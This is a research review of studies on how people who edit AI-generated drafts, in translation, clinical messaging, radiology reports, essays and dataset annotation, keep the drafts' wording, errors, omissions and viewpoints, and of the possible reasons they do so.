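Toral calls post-editese "an exacerbated translationese", which suggests a variety of language with its own features. Later studies support this idea in particular settings. Volkart and Bouillon's *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (2022) examined real translation jobs from English into French. Post-edited texts had a poorer vocabulary, lower lexical density and less varied translation choices than human translations, and tended to be longer. However, the two sets of texts came from different jobs, so their subjects may also have differed. Schumacher (2025) found that students' French translations stayed closer to English syntax when they post-edited neural output than when they translated from scratch.

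The assumption that all post-edited texts share the same features seems to be wrong. Volkart and Bouillon (2023), in *Are post-editese features really universal?*, tested four of these features in two language pairs and with three machine translation systems. Both the language pair and the system had a large influence on the results.

This counts against a single "post-editese", but we would expect it if editors are anchored. An editor who keeps part of a draft keeps features of that system's output, so texts edited from different systems should differ. Features that appeared regardless of the system would instead suggest a cause in the work of editing, such as haste or lower pay. The drop in lexical density below the level of raw output may be an example.

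### How much translators change

In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) made a comparison close to the one the definition of anchoring requires. They hired 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages, to translate passages from English Wikipedia-style articles. Each translator worked from scratch on some documents and corrected machine drafts of others. The drafts came from the October 2021 version of Google Translate and from mBART-50, an open multilingual model. The translators didn't know that there were two systems. Within each language, the three translators together covered every document in all three conditions.

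Median speed rose by 32% (Vietnamese) to 119% (Dutch) with Google's drafts, and by 10% (Arabic) to 95% (Italian) with mBART-50's weaker drafts. Translators left about a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but only about 3% of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones.

The source sentences averaged 21 words, and two people translating a sentence of that length would seldom choose identical wording. So even if every untouched sentence was correct, about a quarter of the edited Dutch text had no human wording in it. Sarti and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the final translations, so their data can't show how many of the untouched sentences needed no correction.

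One example from the study shows both light and heavy editing of mBART-50 drafts. The English sentence was "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around", and the table gives its translations in literal English.

| | Italian | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Internal waterways can be a good theme to found a holiday | Inland water routes can be a good theme to build a holiday |
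| Post-edited | Internal waterways can be a good theme on which to base a holiday | Travelling by inland waterway is not a bad holiday idea |
| From scratch | The waterways of the interior can be an excellent starting point from which to organise a holiday | River travel can be a suitable choice for a holiday |

The Italian editor corrected the verb but kept the rest of the sentence, including the phrase "good theme", while the Vietnamese editor rewrote the whole sentence and removed the phrase. No translator who worked from scratch in either language used it. But the phrase is also in the English source, so the Italian editor may have kept it to stay faithful to the original. Translation editors are always influenced by the source text as well as the draft, and people editing ordinary chatbot responses don't face that second influence in the same form.

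### Language models as translators

Most of this evidence comes from systems that developers have since replaced. Volkart and Bouillon, in *Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, compared older and newer machine translation, including output from a large language model. To assess vocabulary, they measured how much each system varied its translations of the same source word. The language model varied its word choices slightly more than earlier neural systems did, but it still overused common translations, and its syntax followed the source about as closely as theirs did.

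*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared human translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties with output from six language models and two older neural systems. Its index combines six automatic measures of how closely a translation follows the words and grammar of its source, and runs from 0 (free) to 1 (literal). Human translations scored 0.582. The older systems scored 0.61 to 0.62 with their usual way of choosing words, as did the Qwen3 models, but Google's Gemma 4 31B came closer to the human score, at 0.594. Editors have fewer literal phrasings to remove from a draft by a model like Gemma.

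The same dataset contains human revisions of the human translations, and these moved the average only from 0.582 to 0.576. Marmonier and colleagues report that 44% of the revised sentences became less literal and 29% became more so, and conclude that revisers actively correct literal wording. But the correlation between how literal a sentence was and whether the reviser changed it was only 0.03, which accounts for about a thousandth of the variation. It is statistically significant because there were 44,525 sentences. Because people wrote these drafts, the study can't show whether revisers would treat a machine's wording differently.

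In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) studied edited drafts from older language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model. Professional literary translators corrected Italian drafts of 121 segments from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. The researchers compared the drafts and the edited versions with the published Italian translation by counting words that an Italian dictionary of emotions links to feelings such as fear or joy. The published version had 738 of these words. Mistral's draft had 636 before editing and 731 after. The GPT drafts were already close to the published version before editing, with 717 and 718.

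Matching the published version at its most emotional points was harder. The researchers picked its 20 most intense sentences and checked whether each version came near the same intensity. Editing raised the number of matches from 5 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and from 6 to 7 for GPT-4, but lowered it from 6 to 4 for Mistral. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators who had to fix so many of Mistral's errors had little attention left for style. These counts are very small, and the percentages printed beside them don't correspond to a total of 20, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

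The study's check on wording also shows how hard it is to say what an editor should aim for. BLEU, which here measures how much a text's word sequences overlap with the published translation's, rose from 15.9 to 21.2 when translators edited Mistral's draft. It fell from 28.6 to 25.7 for GPT-4 and from 27.1 to 25.3 for GPT-3.5. The translators who edited these better drafts may have been adding their own preferences, which needn't match those of the published translator.

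## Do editors also keep the draft's mistakes, claims and point of view?

Translation editors can check each sentence of a draft against the source text. A doctor editing a reply to a patient has only the patient's question and her own knowledge of medicine. If she relies on the draft, she may keep its factual errors, such as the wrong name for a drug. She may also fail to notice that it omits something important, such as advice to go to hospital, even if every sentence in it is true. On a contested question, an editor may also keep the draft's stance, whether it favours one side or avoids taking one. Most of the evidence on errors and omissions comes from medicine, where hospitals already use language models to draft replies, notes and reports. The evidence on stance comes mainly from people writing essays.

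### Errors in replies to patients

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient messages, each with a model's draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave only general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

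At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average a physician missed two-thirds of them. Only five flagged the problem in the ketoacidosis reply, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without editing it. Since at least 13 missed the error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A developer who discards unedited drafts to remove careless work may therefore still keep some of it, because people can edit a response without checking it.

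Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no such error, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have made the physicians less vigilant. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use. The study is small. Its patients were also fictitious, and a doctor who knows the patient might well have noticed more errors.

Every message came with a draft, so the study can't measure anchoring as the first section defined it. A physician writing alone would be very unlikely to make the same typo in the same drug name, so the draft accounts for nearly all cases of that error. But some physicians might have given outdated vaccine advice or mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without a draft.

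### Errors in radiology reports

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, got a more reassuring result, though from only three readers, a board-certified radiologist and two trainees. They reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from a GPT-4 draft for half of them and from a standard template for the rest. GPT-4 worked from the scans' original reports, and the researchers had it put one to three errors into the drafts for half the scans. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the 59 finished reports.

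The averages imply 8 errors in total across the 30 reports that started as drafts and 11 across the 29 that started as templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If about half of the 30 drafts had planted errors, they originally contained at least 15 or so. The readers must have removed many of these, unless the assessor thought a lot of them too minor to count. Readers also worked faster with drafts, taking a median of 435 seconds per report, compared with 573 with templates.

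However, the template was also a kind of draft, so the study compares two starting texts rather than editing with writing from scratch. The template described a healthy chest, and readers changed whatever the scan contradicted, which means that for a sick patient it initially omitted every abnormal finding. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the model's drafts, which would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to missing ones. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that makes AI for radiology.

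*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* compares editing an AI draft with writing a report alone. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray. One could edit a report from the AI system, Janus-Pro-CXR, and the other wrote a report independently. The assisted reports had a higher average quality score, 4.36 against 4.12, and their scores varied less. They also scored higher on a separate scale for agreement with expert reviewers, 4.30 against 4.14.

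These modest gains don't contradict Biro and colleagues' findings, because a good draft can prevent more mistakes than it introduces, even if editors keep most of the ones it introduces. A developer who wants responses that are accurate on average may do well to start from drafts like these. But the remaining errors come from the model, so they are likely to be the kind it already makes.

### Which mistakes editors notice

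Doctors do correct many facts in drafts about their own patients. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. They compared the drafts and finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences. An edit could belong to more than one category.

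| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone or degree of certainty | 7.2% |

In one example, a draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg. Other clinicians corrected misspelled names, the side of the body or the type of scan. They also added a good deal, with insertions making up 556 of the 1,804 word-level changes. One neurologist added a detailed history of an injury and rewrote the whole assessment.

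These editors had been in the consultation, so the draft wasn't their only source of facts. The physicians in Biro's simulation had only the message and their general knowledge. That probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies also count different things. Guo and colleagues included only notes that clinicians had edited, and they didn't check whether the drafts or the corrections were right. They can show which facts clinicians change, but not how many wrong ones clinicians leave in.

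*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are mostly misheard words, which often make no sense in their sentences. A language model's errors tend to read smoothly, so people editing its drafts probably can't do much better than this.

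The review also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because an editor has to notice that something is missing. This fits the ketoacidosis reply, whose advice about stomach viruses could have been accurate for another child.

Research on mammograms suggests the same thing, although the software there prompts radiologists about an image instead of drafting text. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. They were much better at dismissing false alarms, according to what appears to be an account of the same study in Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

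Visible errors can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' own ratings were correct.

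| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably helped some radiologists reach a rating they wouldn't have reached alone. Accepting a suggested category is also simpler than editing a page of text. Still, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise helps, but a developer can't assume that hiring experts will remove a draft's errors.

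Practice with a system doesn't necessarily make people stricter either. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists reviewed AI reports on 756 chest X-rays. The share they approved without revision rose considerably over time, which the researchers attribute to growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned which imperfections were harmless, but if the reports didn't become more accurate, more of the errors probably got through too.

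### What a reply covers

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring what a draft adds, because the same physicians worked both with and without one. Six radiation oncologists in Boston replied to simulated messages from cancer patients. GPT-4 wrote the 100 patient scenarios and questions, and an oncologist checked and edited them. The physicians first answered as they would in normal practice, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send. Each physician handled 26 messages in both stages, so 56 messages went to two physicians.

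Replies written without a draft averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. By these averages, editors kept 93% of the drafts' extra length, compared with about half in *Beemo*, where professional editors revised responses to general prompts.

The researchers also sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, such as patient education and instructions to come in. The mix of categories in the edited replies did not differ significantly from the mix in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it did differ from the mix in the physicians' own replies (p < 0.0001). The drafts contained more education, more advice on managing symptoms at home and more plans for what to do if things got worse than the physicians' own replies. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to mention what the doctor would do next.

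A 34-word reply has little room for education, so the physicians may have welcomed the extra material in the drafts. Chen and colleagues consider it a possible benefit, and the physicians said the drafts made them more efficient in 77% of cases. It is harder to explain the missing instructions this way. The physicians often told patients to come in when they wrote alone, and they could have added the four words "please come in today" to a draft. They apparently seldom did, since the edited replies resembled the drafts so closely.

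Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. The rise in agreement between physicians on the content of a reply supports this. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.10 when the physicians wrote alone and 0.52 when they edited drafts. Some of that rise could be an improvement, if the drafts reminded both physicians of things that every patient should hear. But two physicians can also agree because neither added something the draft left out.

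In 11 of 156 ratings, the physicians judged that the draft could cause severe harm if nobody edited it, and in one rating, that it could cause death. Most of these drafts misjudged or miscommunicated how urgent the problem was, and few got medical facts wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the dangerous passages survived editing, so their study is better evidence about what replies covered than about errors.

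Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on research that compared models' draft replies with what physicians write to patients. The drafts contained errors and irrelevant detail. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the researchers analysed 146,000 real messages. The drafts often ran too long and left out follow-up questions. Because of the missing questions, a model that learns from these replies gets fewer examples of asking for information before it answers.

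### Drafts that clinicians can ignore

Clinicians in hospitals are freer to reject a draft than people in a simulation, and they often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in hospital pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

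Clinicians can keep a lot of a draft once they decide to use it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. When physicians kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of it reached the patient. Examples from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* show how much this can vary. One physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. Another replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply.

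High overlap in these hospitals is weak evidence of anchoring, since clinicians presumably chose the drafts they already agreed with. In logs from everyday use, the discarded drafts are likely to include the ones with the worst errors, and a dataset made only of edited drafts leaves them out. Annotators who have to return something for every prompt, like the physicians in the two simulations, can't discard a draft so easily.

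### Point of view

Essays call for an opinion more often than replies to patients do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 native English speakers in the United States write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Some asked it for ideas or comments on their own text, while others had it write the whole essay.

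The researchers then divided the 55 participants by how they had used the model. They counted 28 as light users because these participants reported that the model had written less than 40% of their essay, and their chat records were consistent with this. Twelve of the 28 had not used the model to write any of their essay. The other 27 participants were heavy users.

GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing for, against or neither. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than among people without a model, so if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without a model did, but they were about as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings and essay content were similar to those of people without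 a model.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money might write a neutral essay anyway, and might also be more willing to let a model do the work. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure leaves out the light users. The result is therefore an association, and may partly reflect who chose to rely on the model.

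Abdulhai and colleagues' data aren't enough to support their conclusion that the essays fail to convey people's actual opinions. The questionnaires they describe covered language models, creativity and writing preferences, but not whether money brings happiness, so a neutral essay may have accurately reflected its writer's opinion.

The study also looked at writing with a chatbot rather than editing a finished draft. Participants could tell GPT-4o mini which side to argue, or ignore the chatbot. Annotators receive a draft that already takes a position, and they may be told to change only what is wrong. They could be more anchored because the position is there from the start, or less anchored because their job is to read critically. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

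Another part of the study shows that models can push many texts towards the same opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had been modest and varied in direction, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays towards support for the cars. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In the version from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". If models' drafts lean the same way, editors may overlook this as easily as they overlook a stock phrase.

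Experts who pass on a model's text may also pass on its judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that bans reviewers from using AI to write reviews. Each paper had one review that the detector Pangram classified as human and one that it classified as machine-written. The machine-written reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, and less likely to comment on clarity. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. The paper's abstract gives this difference as a full point, but it is 0.3. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may already be more lenient or more hurried than others, so the model may not explain all of these differences.

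Editors sometimes change how confident a draft sounds. About 4% of the edits in Guo and colleagues' clinical notes changed the degree of certainty, typically by softening it. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". After a negative test, one clinician replaced a firm diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, with a suspected drug reaction. These editors had a professional reason to care about overstatement and their own evidence to check the draft against. An annotator editing an essay on money and happiness is unlikely to have either.

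The evidence for anchoring is strongest for what a response covers, because Chen and colleagues compared edited replies with ones the same physicians wrote alone. Editors also leave serious errors in place, but every physician in Biro's study had a draft, so it is unclear how many of those errors they would have made anyway. For point of view, the evidence is an association among people who chose to let a model do much of the writing, and it may not hold for people who edit a finished draft.

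## Why do editors leave so much of a draft in place?

An edited response doesn't show why the editor left a phrase in place. A physician who leaves a misspelled drug name in a reply to a patient didn't want it there, while someone who leaves "Our friendship means the world to me" in an apology may have liked the line or may not have thought it worth changing.

Editors may leave much of a draft in place for at least five reasons. A change may take more work than it is worth, or the editor may not notice what needs changing. Reading the draft may alter what the editor wants, which is called a shifted ideal. The editor may approve of the draft because it is better than what they would have written. The instructions or the pay may favour small changes.

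### Effort

Suppose a draft differs in ten ways from what its editor would have written. Putting them right is worth between 1 and 10 points to the editor, from 1 for a slightly stiff phrase to 10 for a serious mistake. The editor makes a change only when it is worth the work:

make the change if its value > the effort it takes

An editor might see ten possible changes to a draft, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. If each change takes 4 points of effort, the editor makes the six worth 5 to 10 and leaves the other four. If each takes 7 points, the editor makes only the three worth 8, 9 and 10.

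This editor has good reason to stop after six changes. Each change takes 4 points of effort, so making all ten would take 40 points for a gain of 55, a net gain of 15, while stopping after six leaves a net gain of 21. The four departures left in place are 40% of the total number but only 18% of the total value. So small, frequent traits such as stock phrases survive, and the editor is right to think that little is wrong with the text.

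Under the model, editors fix large errors only if they can see them. Checking a claim takes effort whether or not the claim is wrong. If each check takes 4 points of effort and one claim in ten is wrong, an editor uses 40 points of effort for each error found, so checking everything is worthwhile only if fixing a typical error gains more than 40 points. This may partly explain why most physicians in Biro's simulation missed serious mistakes, since 14 of their 18 drafts contained none.

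In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half of the workers only had to say whether each figure was correct, while the other half also had to enter the right number if they rejected it.

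Workers who had to enter a number let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). There was no difference in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics. Extra effort seems to discourage unnecessary changes as well as useful ones, and the effect was small.

### Stopping when the text is good enough

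Psychologists have proposed a similar explanation for why people adjust too little from a starting number. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward until they reach a plausible date. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) found that people who start from a number they thought of themselves tend to stop at the first plausible value, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Many different letters would make an acceptable apology, so an editor who stops once the draft is acceptable may stop after only a few changes.

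But editors don't write the draft themselves. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich reported that people who described their reasoning mentioned adjusting only from numbers they had thought of, not from numbers the experimenter gave them. Paying people to be accurate also rarely moved them further from an experimenter's number, which suggested that lack of effort wasn't what kept them close to it.

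Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered a different explanation, that people often don't know which way to adjust. They asked 249 students ten questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, and gave a starting number for each. They told some students whether the true answer was higher or lower, and offered some a $100 prize for the most accurate answers. The prize moved students further from the starting numbers only if they knew the direction, and for those students it did so on all ten questions.

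In another experiment, students gave estimates and then could revise them for a prize. They moved further away from implausible starting numbers, such as 2005 for the first broadcast of *Seinfeld*, but if anything moved back slightly towards plausible ones. A good draft is like a plausible starting number, so if editing works the same way, paying editors more for accuracy may not reduce anchoring unless they know what is wrong with the draft.

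Beck and colleagues' results fit this. They offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay if they were among the most accurate tenth, and it had no meaningful effect. Nobody told the workers which figures to doubt. However, Beck and colleagues also suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that the workers were already doing their best.

How people adjust from a number is still unsettled. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 898 people and found no sign that time pressure made anchoring stronger. In their study of river lengths, participants with a two-minute limit answered faster but didn't report feeling more hurried than the others, so the pressure may have been too weak. None of the four studies rewarded accuracy. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*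 reports that one attempt to repeat Epley and Gilovich's 2006 experiments failed and another had mixed results.

People may also avoid large changes simply because they are large. In one experiment from *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants adjusted less from a starting number after considering whether the answer lay within a smaller distance of it. An editor might likewise hesitate to cut a whole paragraph, even if replacing it would be easy. But this reluctance can't be very general, because the editors who worked on *Beemo* changed far more of their drafts than their instructions recommended.

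### Not noticing

Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of typing errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the task's definition of a valid figure, although the definition was at the bottom of every screen. Evidently, people don't always apply guidelines they have in front of them. Each rate comes from only a few tables, but the gap is large.

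People also sometimes reject answers they don't understand. One table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged the figure correctly, so most rejected it.

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than their demographics did. Those who had expressed more favourable views of AI a week earlier let more wrong figures through, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes and didn't assign them, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. They also made the first three figures all right for some workers and all wrong for others, which made no difference to how workers treated the next seven. Biro and colleagues suspected that a run of sound drafts had made their physicians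 less vigilant. Beck and colleagues' result doesn't support that idea, but they tested a run of only three figures.

Editors probably leave a model's style in place more because they don't notice it than because changing it takes effort. Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues swapped single words to suit their taste but left most of the model's characteristic words, such as "guiding". Those words would have been just as easy to change, so participants either didn't notice them or saw no reason to change them. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may rely on rules of thumb about AI writing, such as that it uses many em dashes, and overlook broader patterns. They also consider that participants may have thought the remaining features irrelevant to their own style, or the draft close enough to what they would have written.

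### A shifted ideal

A draft can also change what the editor wants. Suppose someone plans to write a short apology, then reads a draft with a paragraph about the value of the friendship. They may come to feel that an apology needs such a paragraph and that their own version would have been curt. They keep the paragraph willingly, and more pay or time wouldn't make them cut it.

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed that this could happen because people who compare something with a starting number look for reasons why the number might be right, and those reasons then come to mind more easily. In one experiment, they asked students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, and then asked for its exact height or, for other students, its width. Some students answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral.

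When both questions were about the same dimension, estimates after the high number were 1.75 standard deviations above those after the low number. When the dimension changed, the gap was 0.24. Strack and Mussweiler concluded that the effect came from what students had recalled about the building's height, which was of little use for judging its width. If the number itself had caused the effect, it should have changed the estimates in both cases.

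By the same reasoning, an editor who reads a draft about destination weddings will find it easier to think of venues and travel costs than of other meanings of "Tourism marriage". The draft then seems more complete than it is, because the material that would show its gaps doesn't come to mind. But the Brandenburg Gate experiment had only 32 participants, and Röseler and colleagues think later experiments have refuted the theory. The theory is a plausible account of how a draft might affect an editor, but it has not been tested directly on editing.

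A 2023 study by Jakesch and others, which Baumler and colleagues cite, found that writing with an opinionated language model influenced both the opinions people expressed and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. That is close to a shifted ideal. But the participants were writing their own text with a model's suggestions, not editing a finished draft, so this is also indirect evidence about editors.

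### Sincere approval

An editor may also keep part of a draft because it meets standards they already had. The nurse who keeps a side effect she had forgotten always wanted a complete answer, and the draft came closer to one than she would have alone. If editors keep text for this reason, they should keep more of good drafts than of bad ones. This happened in LAMP, where higher-rated paragraphs received fewer edits, and in Hazra and colleagues' study, where researchers made fewer changes to abstracts they found easier to read.

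Both results have other explanations, since a fluent text also gives editors less reason to look for faults. Ratings don't help much in choosing between these explanations either. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study felt that the edited texts were as much in their own style as the ones they wrote alone. They may have approved of the model's wording or not noticed it, or the draft may have changed their idea of how they wanted to sound.

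### Instructions and pay

Sometimes editors leave a draft alone because the developer asked them to. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an early large language model, write pairs of sentences for *WANLI*, a dataset for training software to tell whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "99 percent of the seats were occupied" follows from "1 percent of the seats were vacant". Workers labelled each pair and could revise it first. They revised only 3.54% of the 107,885 pairs in the final dataset.

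The 3.54% figure understates how often individual workers made changes. Two workers reviewed each pair, and Liu and colleagues kept a revision only if both workers had revised the pair, and otherwise used the model's version. If the two workers had decided independently, each would have had to revise about 19% of pairs to produce that figure, because 0.19 × 0.19 is about 0.036. They probably tended to revise the same faulty pairs, which would put the individual rate between 3.54% and 19%.

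Liu and colleagues also instructed workers to make minimal revisions that preserved the intended meaning, and to discard any pair that needed a lot of work. They did this because workers who revised freely in pilot studies often simplified the pairs and brought back the repetitive patterns that make human-written datasets of this kind easy to exploit. A model trained on the resulting data also did better on all eight outside tests than one trained on a human-written dataset four times as large. So a low revision rate can be deliberate, and more editing wouldn't necessarily have made the data better.

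The pay also encouraged light editing. Liu and colleagues paid $0.12 per pair, whether or not the worker revised it. The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which works out to about 19 seconds a pair, so spending another 19 seconds on rewording meant giving up $0.12. Flat pay doesn't always lead to light editing, though. The LAMP writers also earned a fixed amount, but they averaged about eight edits a paragraph. They had several minutes for each paragraph, and their job was to find faults.

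### Telling the causes apart

An experiment could separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. The table shows the results to expect if only one cause made a trait of the draft survive editing.

| Cause | Pay more for each useful change | Point out the trait | Ask what editors want before and after they read the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | More changes | More changes only if finding the trait was most of the work | Same answers |
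| Not noticing | More changes only if editors read more closely | More changes | Same answers |
| Shifted ideal | Little effect | Little effect | Answers move towards the draft |
| Sincere approval | Little effect | Little effect | Same standards, which the draft meets |
| Instructions and pay | More changes if pay was the obstacle, few if a rule was | Little effect until the rule or pay changes | Same answers |

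Simmons and colleagues' results suggest combining the first two tests. One group of editors would get extra pay, one would have the trait pointed out, one would get both, and one would get neither. If only the group that gets both makes more changes, the editors hadn't noticed the trait and wouldn't have thought it worth fixing without the extra pay.

Telling editors that a word is typical of AI suggests that they should remove it. Researchers could reduce this problem by also highlighting ordinary words and counting how many of those the editors remove.

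Asking people what they want is harder. Someone who has written down a wish may stick to it, so it would be better to ask some people before they see the draft and others afterwards. People can say how long a reply should be or which side an essay should take, but few could say in advance whether they want the word "guiding". To study wording, researchers could give two groups different drafts and later show everyone both. If people sincerely approve of what they keep, the groups should agree on which draft is better. If reading a draft changes what people want, each group should lean towards the one it read first.

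Existing studies rule out some causes. Physicians who left a misspelled drug name in a draft didn't want it there, either from the start or because the draft had changed their preferences. It is still unclear whether they skipped the check because it took effort or read the name and missed the mistake. Adding an instruction to come in would have taken physicians in Chen and colleagues' study only a few words, so effort probably doesn't explain why they left it out. But they may not have noticed that it was missing, may have come to agree with the draft's less urgent advice, or may have thought that advice was better from the start.

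The instructions can't explain why participants kept so much of the draft in personal letters, since participants were told to make the text sound like themselves. But Baumler and colleagues didn't ask them beforehand how they wanted their letters to sound, so the data can't distinguish people who didn't notice the model's wording from people who had come to like it.

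## How much variety and independent judgement is left when many people edit model drafts?

The effect of a kept phrase on a dataset depends on how many editors keep it, whatever their reasons. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, different people's edited texts were much more alike than the texts they wrote alone. Developers employ many editors partly to get varied responses and several opinions on what a good response is, and a shared draft can reduce both.

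### Faster replies, more repetition

Some charities train staff to answer hateful posts online with calm, factual replies. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) wanted more examples of such replies while using less of these experts' time. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on replies that experts had written, then used it to generate 2,700 pairs of hateful messages and replies. Five experts accepted, edited or discarded the replies.

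The researchers also tried filtering the drafts before experts saw them. Two non-experts scored each reply from 0 (not suitable) to 3 (extremely good), and experts saw only the replies that both had scored at least 1 or, in a stricter version, at least 2. Another filter used a classifier instead of people. In the table, a higher repetition rate means that the same word sequences recur more often within a stretch of 1,000 words, and lower novelty means that replies overlap more with GPT-2's training examples.

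| Drafts the experts saw | Share of drafts that passed | Expert time per usable reply | Repetition rate | Novelty | Share the experts accepted or edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (written alone) | – | 480 s | 2.72 | – | – |
| All drafts | 100% | 76 s | 3.56 | 0.73 | 45% |
| At least 1 from both scorers | 33% | 72 s | 4.31 | 0.70 | 54% |
| Passed by the classifier | 40% | 68 s | 4.48 | 0.68 | 63% |
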